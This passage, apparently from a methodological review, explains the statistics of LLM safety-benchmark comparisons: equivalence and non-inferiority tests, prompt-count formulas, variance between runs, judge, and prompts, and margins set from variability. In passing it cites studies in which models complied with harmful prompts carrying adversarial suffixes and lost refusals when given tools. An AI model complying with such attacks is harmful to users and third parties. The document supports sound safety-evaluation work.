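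The 16 audited claims came from method papers, model cards and software vendors' documentation. Ten described the loss only with words like "negligible", and the other six gave a measured result rather than a limit set in advance. None of the 16 sources released the item-by-item results for the tasks in its claim, so no outsider could run a paired test. But Singh had enough information to check the number of test items in 11 of the evaluations, and by his formula 10 were large enough for a 2-point margin.

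### How many prompts does a test need?

Singh's formula for the number of items is:

n = p_d × ((z₁₋α + z₁₋β) / m)²

Here α is the chance of a false pass, usually 5%, and 1 − β is the *power*, the chance that a candidate with no true change will pass, usually 80%. The z-values are the matching points on a bell curve, 1.645 and 0.842. For MMLU, the median discordance was 0.14, so a margin of 2 points gives:

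0.14 × ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.02)² ≈ 2,164 questions.

This is the right answer for a non-inferiority test, but Singh presents it as the requirement for the two-sided TOST, and for that it is too low. An appendix explains why the first z-value should be one-sided, which is correct. The mistake is in the second. When the true change is zero, a candidate can fail the equivalence test because the observed difference is too high or because it is too low. For the total chance of failure to be 20%, each of these must have a chance of 10%, so the formula needs z₁₋β/₂, which is 1.282:

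0.14 × ((1.645 + 1.282) / 0.02)² ≈ 3,000 questions.

With 2,164 questions, the chance of failing is 20% on each side, so the power is about 60%. Lakens's formula uses β/2, and his exact calculations agree with it. For two separate groups and a margin of half a standard deviation, his table gives 70 people per group, while Singh's choice of z-value would give 50.

The correction raises all of Singh's two-sided requirements by 39%. The comparison of two compressed models on school mathematics problems would have needed about 3,780 problems instead of 2,730. The correction also affects the audit's one borderline claim, from the paper that introduced GPTQ, which used 1,838 test items. Singh couldn't classify this claim because he estimated that it needed between 1,364 and 4,328 items, depending on the discordance. The corrected range starts at about 1,890, so 1,838 items are slightly too few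 even at the low end. The other ten evaluations still have enough items at the discordance Singh assumed for each.

Both versions of the formula assume that the candidate is exactly as good as the baseline. If the candidate has a true drop δ that is smaller than the margin m, the test has to distinguish δ from m, so m − δ replaces m in the formula. The table gives the approximate number of prompts needed for a 2-point margin and 80% power.

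| Discordance | Non-inferiority, no true drop | Equivalence, no true change | Non-inferiority, true drop of 1 point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 770 | 1,070 | 3,100 |
| 10% | 1,550 | 2,140 | 6,200 |
| 14% | 2,160 | 3,000 | 8,700 |

Halving the margin has the same effect as a true drop of half the margin: it quadruples the number of prompts.

The formula doesn't include the benchmark's difficulty. GPQA, a set of hard science questions, had a lower median baseline accuracy than MMLU (37% compared with 49%), but it needs about a third as many questions because its discordance was only 4.8%. Difficulty does limit how high discordance can be. Two models that are each 95% safe can disagree on at most 10% of prompts, which would happen if they failed on entirely different ones. High safety scores therefore make a margin in percentage points easier to test.

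With 400 prompts and one run of each model, a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin has 80% power only if the two models get different verdicts on fewer than about 2.6% of the prompts. The actual rate may be higher, because even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of the verdicts in Larsen's study changed when he reran the same model.

Discordance can be much lower when a change barely affects the answers. In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, the less strict form of the technique changed only 2 to 4 of 953 verdicts. The formulas become unreliable when so few verdicts change. If none change, the estimated standard error is zero, and even a 50-prompt benchmark would appear to prove equivalence within any margin. It is safer to calculate an upper bound on the discordance, since the drop can't be larger than the share of verdicts that changed. With no changes in 50 prompts, the true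 discordance could still be as high as 5.8% at the 95% level, which is too high for a 3-point margin. With no changes in 200 prompts, the bound is 1.5%, which is within that margin.

### Tests that only detect a drop

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, also compare models one question at a time, but they test whether a model has become worse at all. They use a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which ignores every question on which the models agree. If the new model is no worse, each remaining answer should be as likely to have changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right, like the toss of a fair coin. In the earlier example, 12 answers changed for the worse and 8 for the better. A fair coin would give 12 or more heads in 20 tosses about 25% of the time, so the test finds no significant drop. However, the same data could not rule out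 a drop of 2 points either.

Kübler and colleagues tried the test on compressed versions of several models, using up to 25,282 questions on general abilities. They also report standard errors, and adding 1.645 standard errors to each drop gives the upper bound for a non-inferiority test.

| Model and change | Drop | Standard error | Significant drop? | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
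| Llama 8B, same model rerun | −0.02 | 0.07 | No | 0.10 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit (FP8-dynamic) | 0.20 | 0.13 | No | 0.41 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit cache | 0.29 | 0.14 | Yes | 0.52 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit cache | 0.79 | 0.19 | Yes | 1.10 |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 0.22 | Yes | 2.09 |

The test flags the 8-bit cache on both Llama models, yet both would pass a 2-point margin, and the larger model would also pass a 1-point margin. The 4-bit version has an observed drop below 2 points but fails a 2-point margin because the upper bound on the drop is 2.09. Kübler and colleagues accept that a model with some loss can still be useful. Their test is better suited to finding software bugs, where the correct loss is zero, than to judging updates where some loss is tolerable.

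Earlier researchers have been criticised for treating any drop of up to 2 points as negligible without considering the error in the estimate. The criticism is fair if they compared only the observed drop with a fixed number. A non-inferiority test takes the error into account by comparing the upper confidence bound on the drop with the margin. The developer still has to justify a margin of 2 points.

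*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) applies the same kind of test to safety data. It compares how often seven models that can process images refuse unsafe requests with and without access to tools. On all three benchmarks, every model lost significantly more refusals than it gained when it had tools. On VLSBench, Kimi-K2.5 lost 236 refusals and gained 192, so 428 verdicts changed for a net loss of 44 refusals.

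Kübler and colleagues also suggest reducing the amount of testing by removing questions whose verdicts are unlikely to change. They ran the original Llama 8B ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found that 5,604 never changed between right and wrong. Removing those would nearly halve the number of questions and keep 89% of the changes that the 8-bit cache caused.

A developer who did this with a safety benchmark would have to adjust the margin. If half of the prompts are removed and none of their verdicts would have changed, a 1-point drop on the full benchmark becomes a 2-point drop on the remaining prompts, so a 2-point margin must become a 4-point one. The removed prompts would also include those that the baseline always refuses, so the shortened benchmark would not detect it if the candidate started to answer some of them.

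## Why does the same model score differently when tested again, and how is that measured?

The baseline's standard deviation of 0.8 points comes from ten runs with the same 400 prompts, wording, judge and copy of the model, so it reflects only what varied between those runs. A different judge or set of prompts might move the score by more than 0.8 points, and ten more runs with the same setup would not show this.

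| Source of variation | Does repeating the run reveal it? | Another way to measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random word choice | Yes | Calculate it from the results for each prompt |
| Rounding in the hardware | Only partly | Repeat on other machines and dates |
| Randomness in the judge | Yes, if the judge scores every run afresh | Judge the same answers several times |
| Choice of judge | No | Use a second judge or human labels |
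| Choice of prompts | No | Compare the results across prompts |
| Prompt format | No | Repeat with several formats |
| Random seed in training | No | Train several copies |

### Random word choice

A model that picks its words partly at random has some probability p of answering a given prompt safely. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) treats every answer as an independent trial with a fixed chance of failure, much as engineers treat repeated tests of an electronic part.

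If a safe answer counts as 1 and an unsafe one as 0, the variance of a single answer is p(1 − p). This is zero when the model always does the same thing and largest when p is one half. The score is the average of N such answers, one per prompt. If the answers are independent, the variance of the score between runs is:

σ² = (average of p(1 − p) over the prompts) / N

In the running example, σ is about 0.008 and N is 400, so the average of p(1 − p) is about 0.026. A baseline would produce this if, for example, it always answered 360 of the prompts safely and had a 50% chance of answering each of the other 40 safely. Its score would average 95% with a standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points.

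If a model has probability p of failing a prompt, two runs disagree on that prompt with probability 2p(1 − p). Two runs of the baseline would therefore disagree on about 5% of the prompts, or 20 out of 400. This is more than the 2.6% disagreement at which a single-run comparison on 400 prompts has a good chance of passing a 2-point margin, even though the model has not changed.

Models with the same average score can differ in how much their scores vary between runs. A model that always failed the same 20 prompts would also average 95%, but it would get the same score every time. A model with a 95% chance of answering each prompt safely would have a standard deviation of 1.09 points, the highest possible at this average with independent answers.

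For a benchmark of 100 prompts, the ceiling on the standard deviation between runs is 5.0 points, which applies when the model is equally likely to pass or fail every prompt. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) gave six open models 100 harmful prompts, each with a string of text designed to make the model comply, and repeated this with five random seeds. The standard deviations for the unmodified models ranged from 1.8 to 4.8 points, so the highest was close to the ceiling. The paper's single-run scores for unmodified Llama 3 under this attack vary from 72% to 84% between tables. Chu and colleagues say that differences between seeds are enough to explain such small discrepancies. But 72% is nearly three standard deviations below that model's five-seed average of 80.2%, so something else may have differed too.

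A standard deviation well above the ceiling would mean that many answers had shifted together, for example because a provider had changed its system between runs. Broadwater warns that such changes may make a deployed system's answers correlated, in which case the usual uncertainty estimates would be too small. A developer can check for this by estimating p(1 − p) for each prompt from its ten verdicts, multiplying by 10/9 to correct for the small number of runs, and putting the average across prompts into the formula. If the standard deviation of the ten total scores is much larger than the result, something changed between runs.

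Larsen measured variation as the share of his 876 harmful prompts whose verdict changed at least once across five seeds. That share mostly rose with temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random as it increases.

| Temperature | Average | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.8% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 13.9% | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
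| 0.7 | 16.8% | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 19.4% | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

These percentages aren't standard deviations, and they rise with the number of seeds. A prompt with a 90% chance of a safe answer has a 41% chance of showing a change over five runs and a 65% chance over ten. The percentages also depend on which labels the judge can use. Larsen's judge labelled each answer a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and 24.9% of prompts changed label with all temperatures combined. Counting partial compliance as a refusal reduced this to 11.4%, and counting it as compliance reduced it to 17.8%.

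The unstable prompts were concentrated in a few subjects. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers received the same label. Of the 112 prompts about copyright, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. A benchmark's run-to-run standard deviation can therefore depend heavily on how many borderline requests it includes.

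Fine-tuning can also make a model's score more variable. When Fraser and colleagues repeated their 440-prompt test five times, the fine-tuned models' scores generally had a wider range than the base models' scores. This is probably because the base models refused many requests almost every time, so the variance p(1 − p) for those requests was close to zero, and fine-tuning made the refusals less certain. A developer therefore can't assume that the candidate's standard deviation equals the baseline's.

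### Rounding in the hardware

Answers can still change at temperature zero because computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

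The same prompt can get a different answer depending on how many other people are using the system, because companies save money by processing many users' requests in one batch. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and the company Thinking Machines Lab has identified this as a main reason models seem inconsistent to users.

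*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured this effect in four open models working on mathematics and programming problems by tracking the probability each model gave its most likely next word as the batch size varied. The typical standard deviation of that probability was 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points with BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and 0.03 to 0.08 points with FP16, which also uses 16 bits but rounds less coarsely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites research that proposed more precise number formats for this reason.

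Such a small shift affects the model's choice only when two words are almost tied. But an answer may contain hundreds of words, and once one word changes, all the later ones can change too. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), models always chose the most likely word, yet only 12% to 58% of their answers were identical between runs. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B gave identical answers with all five seeds on 73% of prompts, compared with 18% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

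Most of these changes don't affect whether the answer is safe. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts changed, and the changes in opposite directions almost cancelled out. If those are the rates of disagreement between two runs, and the changes are independent, the score on a 400-prompt benchmark would have a standard deviation of 0.35 to 0.73 percentage points. At the upper end, a model at temperature zero would vary nearly as much as the baseline in the example. Larger variation may be possible, since *Stochastic CHAOS* cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on ordinary tasks varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.

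Repeated runs include this variation only to the extent that conditions vary between them. Ten runs on one idle server would miss the effects of heavy traffic and of different chips, drivers or software versions. If a developer measured the baseline in March and the candidate in September on new servers, the observed drop would include any effect of the new servers. Running both models on the same equipment in the same period is safer. For its main comparisons, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* measures the compared conditions within a single job.

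### The judge

A judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. To measure this, Larsen looked at prompts that a model had answered identically with all five seeds at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge, gave mixed verdicts on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and on 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

At least 9 of the 81 changed verdicts for Qwen 2.5 at temperature zero must therefore have come from the judge alone. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the rest of Qwen's answers, it would have produced about 50 changed verdicts on its own. The prompts with identical answers may not be typical, however. Some of the judge's inconsistency was probably avoidable, because Larsen left it at its default temperature of 1.0.

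*MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark of conversations that include images, reports much steadier judging. Its judge scored the same answers three times, and the standard deviation of the average score was very small for most models. This is good evidence that the averages are stable, but individual scores could still have changed in ways that cancelled out, as they did in *Behind Aggregate Scores*.

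If the judge scores each run afresh, the baseline's 0.8 points of run-to-run variability already include the judge's randomness, but not the effect of switching to a different judge. In Larsen's study, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku classified the same 35,005 answers and agreed on 89.1% of them. Llama labelled 87.0% of the answers as refusals and Haiku 80.4%, so switching from Llama to Haiku lowered the refusal rate by 6.6 points.

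A judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient distorts a comparison only slightly if its bias is the same for the baseline and the candidate. The distortion is greater when the candidate gives the kinds of answers that the judge tends to mislabel. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on five kinds of task and tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts. Some models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions responded to harmful requests with a single letter or other nonsense. Llama Guard, an automated safety classifier, labelled many of these answers unsafe. Rerunning the benchmark would probably repeat the mistake and make the result look more trustworthy.

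What the developer counts as a failure matters as well. Broadwater collected 100 answers at temperature zero to each of 90 prompts, and compared two models under three definitions:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also other failures to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

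With 9,000 answers from each model, chance can't explain much of the change in the ratio. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers, and whether that counts as a safety failure depends on what the test is for.

### Tests with several turns

*When No Benchmark Exists* uses a more complicated test, in which a third model, the auditor, writes the user's side of a conversation. The auditor's messages change from run to run, so the model under test doesn't get exactly the same prompts each time. The researchers ran eight Norwegian-language scenarios about safety and legal issues ten times each.

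The typical error falls from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine because of how it is calculated. According to an appendix, these are errors in the score for a single scenario, measured against the average of the same ten runs. Leaving out one run moves the average by exactly one ninth of that run's distance from the ten-run average, so the nine-run error must be 8.3 / 9, or 0.9. The ratio would be the same however much the scores varied between runs.

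Comparing scores with the average from an unlimited number of runs is more useful. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a single run would typically be off by nearly 9 points and a ten-run average by about 2.8. Averaging the ten-run scores over all eight scenarios would reduce the error to only about 1 point if the scenarios vary independently. Ten runs may therefore be enough to detect the 5- to 20-point differences the researchers are looking for, but the fall from 8.3 to 0.9 doesn't show that they are.

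The researchers also tried different auditors and judges, and estimated how much of the variation in scores each factor explains after allowing for the others. The estimates were 0.52 for the model under test, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge (these need not add up to 1). They argue that much of the judge's effect cancels out when the same judge scores two models. The auditor's effect doesn't cancel out in this way, because a stronger auditor probes harder and can shrink the gap between models. Repeating the test with the same auditor and judge would not reveal either effect.

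### The choice of prompts

The standard error of 0.25 points for the baseline's ten-run average applies only to these 400 prompts. That may be enough to check whether an update has broken something, but not to support a claim about harmful requests in general.

The uncertainty from the choice of prompts depends on how much p varies from one prompt to another. If p̄ is the average of p, a single answer to a randomly chosen prompt has a variance of p̄(1 − p̄), which splits into two parts:

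p̄(1 − p̄) = (average of p(1 − p)) + (variance of p)

This is simple algebra, because the average of p² appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign on the right and cancels out. For the baseline, the numbers are:

0.0475 = 0.0256 + 0.0219

Dividing each variance by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.80 points for random variation between runs and 0.74 points for the choice of prompts. Because the variances add, the total standard deviation for one run is √(0.80² + 0.74²), or 1.09 points.

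More runs shrink only the part that comes from random variation. Miller gives the same decomposition and points out that further runs make almost no difference once this part is much smaller than the other.

| Runs | Standard error for these 400 prompts | Standard error for prompts in general |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.74 |

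To calculate the right-hand column from real data, a developer averages the verdicts for each prompt, then divides the standard deviation of those 400 averages by √400. A common mistake is to treat ten runs as 4,000 separate prompts, which would give a standard error of 0.34 points instead of the correct 0.78.

When two models answer the same prompts, what counts is how much the difference between them varies from prompt to prompt. With K runs of each model, the variance of the observed drop is:

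(variance of (p_B − p_C)) / N + (average of p_B(1 − p_B) + average of p_C(1 − p_C)) / (N × K)

where B is the baseline and C the candidate. The result depends on how closely the two models' probabilities correlate across prompts. In the example, the standard error of the drop was 0.38 points for these 400 prompts. If the correlation is 0.9, including the choice of prompts raises it to 0.51, and the upper bound for the true drop rises from about 1.6 to 1.7 points. If the correlation is only 0.5, the standard error is 0.84 and the upper bound is 2.3 points. The candidate passed a fixed 2-point margin when the claim covered only these prompts, but with the lower correlation it would fail if the claim covered prompts in general.

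*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimated both kinds of variation for many pairs of models. When two models answered the same questions, random variation in their answers usually mattered more than the choice of questions, so extra runs help more when comparing two models than when estimating one model's score. In the paper's examples, combining paired answers with averaging over several runs reduced the noise by a factor of three to six.

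Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the number of runs needed, unless the developer wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature. He imagines a true/false test on which the model's probability of a correct answer, p, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the run-to-run variance, which is the average of p(1 − p), is 1/6 and the variance of p across questions is 1/12, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, every p becomes either 0 or 1, so the run-to-run variance disappears, but the variance of p rises to 1/4. The total is the same, but more runs can no longer reduce it.

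Changing the temperature can also change the score itself. The Llama models that Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at zero, but temperature made no clear difference to their Mistral models. Broadwater found that GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate instead fell from about 8% at temperature zero to 3% at 0.8. The most relevant setting is the one users will have, and a developer who sets a variance-based margin should measure the standard deviation there too.

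### Groups of related prompts

The calculation so far assumes the prompts are unrelated, which is often false. The full version of SORRY-Bench, for example, rewrites each harmful request in several styles. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so ten versions of one request provide less information than ten different requests.

*Clustered standard errors* correct for this. They add up the products of the deviations from the average for every pair of prompts in the same group. If the scores within a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three general benchmarks:

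| Benchmark | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | Questions about the same passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | Questions about the same passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | Translations of the same question | 0.86 | 1.62 |

On DROP the correct figure is three times the ordinary one, while on RACE-H the grouping hardly matters.

When all the groups are the same size, the correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group. Suppose the 400 prompts in the example were 40 requests, each written in ten versions, with a correlation of 0.2. The variance would be 2.8 times as large, and the standard error for prompts in general would rise from 0.78 to 1.31 points. The benchmark would be about as informative as 143 unrelated prompts. To compare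 two models, the developer applies the same correction to the differences between the two models' scores on each prompt.

Another option is a *two-level model*. The lower level describes repeated answers to one prompt, and the upper level describes how the prompts differ from one another. In a typical version, the log-odds of a safe answer to prompt i are:

a + uᵢ for the baseline, and a + b + uᵢ + wᵢ for the candidate.

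The term a sets the baseline's general level of safety, and b is the typical change between the models. The term uᵢ describes how easy prompt i is, and wᵢ is how much the change on that prompt differs from b. The statistical model treats uᵢ and wᵢ as random draws from a wider population of prompts, so the uncertainty about b covers new prompts as well as these 400. The developer can add terms for groups of related prompts or for shifts that affect a whole run.

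Clustered standard errors need fewer assumptions than the two-level model, but they become unreliable when there are few groups. The two-level model also estimates how much variation comes from each source, which helps a developer decide whether to add prompts or runs. But it requires the developer to assume a shape for the distribution of prompt difficulty and to convert the result from log-odds to points before comparing it with a margin.

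### Prompt format and training

Ten identical runs all use the same system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) and the same conversation template. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier findings that both of these, along with the wording of the requests, can affect safety scores. Presentation can change scores far more than random variation between runs does. For example, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold, which split questions into parts, lowered the pooled score by 7.3 points. The effect of format cancels out in a comparison only if it changes the baseline's and the candidate's scores by the same amount. A developer can check this by testing both models in several formats and seeing whether the drop stays about the same.

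Training is random too, because a random seed determines details such as the order of the examples. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned each combination of base model and dataset five times, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the five copies of a small Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests after four passes through the training data.

Some of that nine-point range comes from random word choice, since the copies answered at a temperature of 0.7. But with 440 prompts and scores around 78%, word choice can produce a standard deviation of at most 2.0 points, which would typically spread five scores over 4.6 points. The training seed therefore probably accounts for a good part of the range, although this range was the widest of many that the researchers examined. The copies' scores still differed at temperature zero, where Fraser and colleagues attribute any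 variation to the seed.

If a developer used one of these copies as the baseline and set the margin at twice its run-to-run standard deviation, the margin would be at most about 4 points. The safest and least safe copies differed by more than twice that margin, even though they were trained the same way. Rejecting the least safe copy would still be reasonable, because users would get that copy, not an average of the five. But rejecting it wouldn't show a flaw in the training method, and a good result for one copy wouldn't justify skipping the tests after retraining with a new seed.

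## How is a margin computed from the baseline's variability, and how is it tested?

An unchanged model can fail a test that uses a fixed margin. Suppose a developer sets a margin of 0.5 points and tests the baseline in the running example against itself, with ten runs on each side. The true drop is zero, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.36 points, so the upper bound on the drop is typically about 0.6 points above the observed drop. The baseline would pass only about 38% of the time.

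The result depends heavily on how noisy the benchmark is. The table uses the same 0.5-point margin throughout.

| Run-to-run standard deviation | Chance that an unchanged model passes with 10 runs | Runs of each model for an 80% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 points | 97% | 5 |
| 0.8 points | 38% | 32 |
| 1.5 points | 18% | 112 |

Real evaluations have this problem too. *SPRING-5* (2026) measures whether rewriting the documentation for software tools makes AI agents more efficient. It also compared runs of one model with identical documentation. The ratio between their totals should have been 1, but it crossed a conventional threshold of 0.90 in 11.9% of comparisons and one of 1.05 in 19.0%. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), two identical runs over 20 cases differed by 5.6 percentage points in accuracy.

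One response to a noisy benchmark is to keep the margin fixed and do more runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends setting the threshold at the smallest change that would alter the decision, then using the variance from a pilot to work out how many tasks and runs the test needs. A variance-based margin instead widens with the noise, which keeps the number of runs manageable but gives the developer less control over how large a drop it accepts.

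### Turning a standard deviation into a margin

A developer can calculate a margin from s, the baseline's measured standard deviation, in several ways. The table applies them to the running example, assuming s stays at 0.8 points as the developer adds runs.

| Rule | Margin with 10 baseline runs | Margin with 40 baseline runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × s | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Repeatability limit, 2.8 × s | 2.2 | 2.2 |
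| 2 × standard error of the baseline's average | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 × s, with a floor of 0.5 and a cap of 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The margin can be set to k times s, the standard deviation of the baseline's scores across runs. With k = 2, the largest tolerated drop would put the candidate's average score at a level that only about 2% of the baseline's runs fall below. With k = 1, about 16% of them would fall below it. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* suggests multipliers such as 0.5 or 0.8 for the variability among human annotators, and argues that the resulting margin reflects differences that people already tolerate. The argument is weaker for safety scores, because a developer that tolerates an occasional bad run hasn't agreed to a model whose average run is that bad.

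Measurement scientists use the **repeatability limit** to check whether two single results from the same method are consistent. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so 95% of differences fall within 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.8σ. This is a sensible check on two single runs of one model, but a wide margin for a true drop, because it would allow unsafe answers to rise from 5.0% to 7.2%. A true drop of that size would often be visible despite the noise, since the candidate would score more than 2.2 points below the baseline in about half of all single-run comparisons.

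Setting the margin at a multiple of the standard error doesn't work, because the margin and the standard error of the observed drop shrink at the same rate as the developer adds runs, so extra testing never makes it easier to pass. With a margin of two standard errors, an unchanged model passes only about 40% of the time, whether the developer does ten runs or a thousand. A candidate with any true drop, however small, will almost certainly fail once there are enough runs.

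One rule sets the margin at **a multiple of s, with a floor and a cap**. A model that gives nearly the same answers every time has an s close to zero, so without a floor its margin would be close to zero too. In the example, a floor of 0.5 points equals two prompts out of 400. The cap keeps the margin on a very noisy benchmark from growing wide enough to allow a harmful drop. The developer has to justify the floor and the cap without reference to the noise, and so still has to decide how much harm is acceptable.

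The cap is easy to test because the candidate only has to pass a fixed-margin test at the cap as well as the variance-based one. The floor gives the candidate a second way to pass. If passing either of the two tests at the 5% level is enough, the chance of a false pass could be as high as 10%. Testing each at the 2.5% level keeps that chance within 5%.

### Which runs should count?

The margin also depends on what the developer varies between the runs used to calculate s. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied function calling, in which a model writes structured commands for other software. They compared plain reruns with runs in which they reworded the prompts without changing the meaning. The typical standard deviation was 11 to 58 times larger with rewording, depending on the model.

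If rewording raised the standard deviation elevenfold in the running example, the margin at k = 2 would rise from 1.6 points to almost 18. A developer that wants its result to hold across wordings should therefore give both models the same set of wordings and compare their scores wording by wording. It can still calculate s from repeated runs with unchanged wording.

Those repeats should be planned. *SPRING-5* first estimated its noise from cases in which a method happened to leave the documentation unchanged. On one model, this estimate suggested that noise never crossed the 0.90 threshold, but a direct measurement found that it did so 9.2% of the time. The first estimate used few cases, and the paper had concluded from it that this model was much less noisy than the other.

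Each benchmark also needs its own s. *Beyond Leaderboards* sets a separate threshold for each metric because the noise differs so much between them. One automated judge changed 16.2% of its verdicts on repeated items even at temperature zero.

### How many runs does the rule need?

For a non-inferiority test with a 5% chance of a false pass, an 80% chance of passing an unchanged model, and the same σ for both models, the number of runs of each is:

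n = 2 × (2.49 × σ / m)²

The 2.49 is the sum of the two z-values, 1.645 and 0.842. If the margin m is kσ, then σ cancels:

n = 2 × (2.49 / k)²

This gives 13 runs of each model for k = 1, 6 for k = 1.5 and 4 for k = 2, however noisy the benchmark is, so a developer can plan the test before measuring the noise.

These are minimum figures, partly because they assume the candidate is exactly as safe as the baseline. If the true drop is δ, k − δ/σ replaces k in the formula. In the running example, a true drop of 0.9 points would be 1.125σ, so a test with k = 2 would need 17 runs instead of 4. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) reports a similar increase for a fixed margin of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, from 12 runs per method if two methods were identical to about 42 if they truly differed by the observed 0.0056.

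A two-sided test also needs more runs. For copies of biological drugs, *An evaluation roadmap for critical quality attributes from tier 1* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2018) used a margin of 1.5 standard deviations. It found that nine batches of each product would give 80% power if the true averages differed by an eighth of a standard deviation.

All of these calculations assume the margin is known. In practice the developer knows only s, and accounting for that uncertainty takes more runs.

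### Why s can't stand in for σ

If ten runs have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation, σ, is 0.55 to 1.46, so a margin of 2σ could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 points. Two runs are almost useless for estimating σ. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, two runs of each method gave an interval for σ of about 0.004 to 0.145, a nearly fortyfold range.

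Campbell (2020), in *Equivalence testing for standardized effect sizes in linear regression*, argues that a test is invalid if its margin is a multiple of the observed standard deviation, s. A hypothesis has to be about the unknown true values, but "the true drop is at least 2 × s" changes every time the developer collects new data. The valid hypothesis is "the true drop is at least 2 × σ", where σ is the true standard deviation, and a test of it has to allow for the uncertainty about σ.

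The simple test ignores that uncertainty and compares the upper bound on the drop with k × s as if k × s were fixed. If s happens to overestimate σ, the margin is too wide and a candidate with too large a true drop can pass. The table shows how often the simple test would accept a candidate whose true drop is exactly kσ, which should be 5% of the time.

| Multiplier | False passes with 10 runs of each model | False passes with very many runs |
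| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 6% | 9% |
| 2 | 8% | 12% |
| 2.8 | 12% | 17% |

More runs don't solve the problem, because the test's allowance for error shrinks as fast as the error in the margin does. Campbell found the same pattern in simulations with two million datasets per setting. The invalid test produced too many false passes in large samples and was slightly too strict in small ones. The effect was small because he used multipliers of 1 or less and estimated the standard deviation from both groups.

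The two tests also gave similar results in the study of organic food and moral judgements that Lakens used as an example. With 184 people and a margin of 0.48 standard deviations, Campbell obtained a p-value of 0.0014 from the invalid test and 0.0012 from the valid one. He also points out that Lakens seems to have miscalculated the margin in points as 0.384, when Lakens's figures give 0.429. The choice of test matters more for safety scores because developers have few runs and may use a larger k. In the running example with k = 2, the uncertainty in the margin is about as large as the uncertainty in the drop.

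### A test that allows for both uncertainties

The null hypothesis is that the true drop minus kσ is at least zero. The developer estimates this quantity as d − k × s and calculates an upper bound for it:

U = d − k × s + √((u − d)² + k² × (s − ℓ)²)

Here u is the 95% upper bound on the drop, and ℓ is the 95% lower limit for σ. The candidate passes if U is below zero. The lower limit for σ matters because the danger is that the true margin is narrower than it looks. For n baseline runs it is:

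ℓ = s × √((n − 1) / χ²)

where χ² is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For ten runs that percentile is 16.9, so ℓ is 0.58 points.

The formula squares and adds the two distances because, if the scores follow a bell curve, the errors are independent and unlikely to both be at their worst at once. It is approximate and slightly cautious. With ten runs and k = 2, it allows about 4% false passes, compared with 8% for the simple test.

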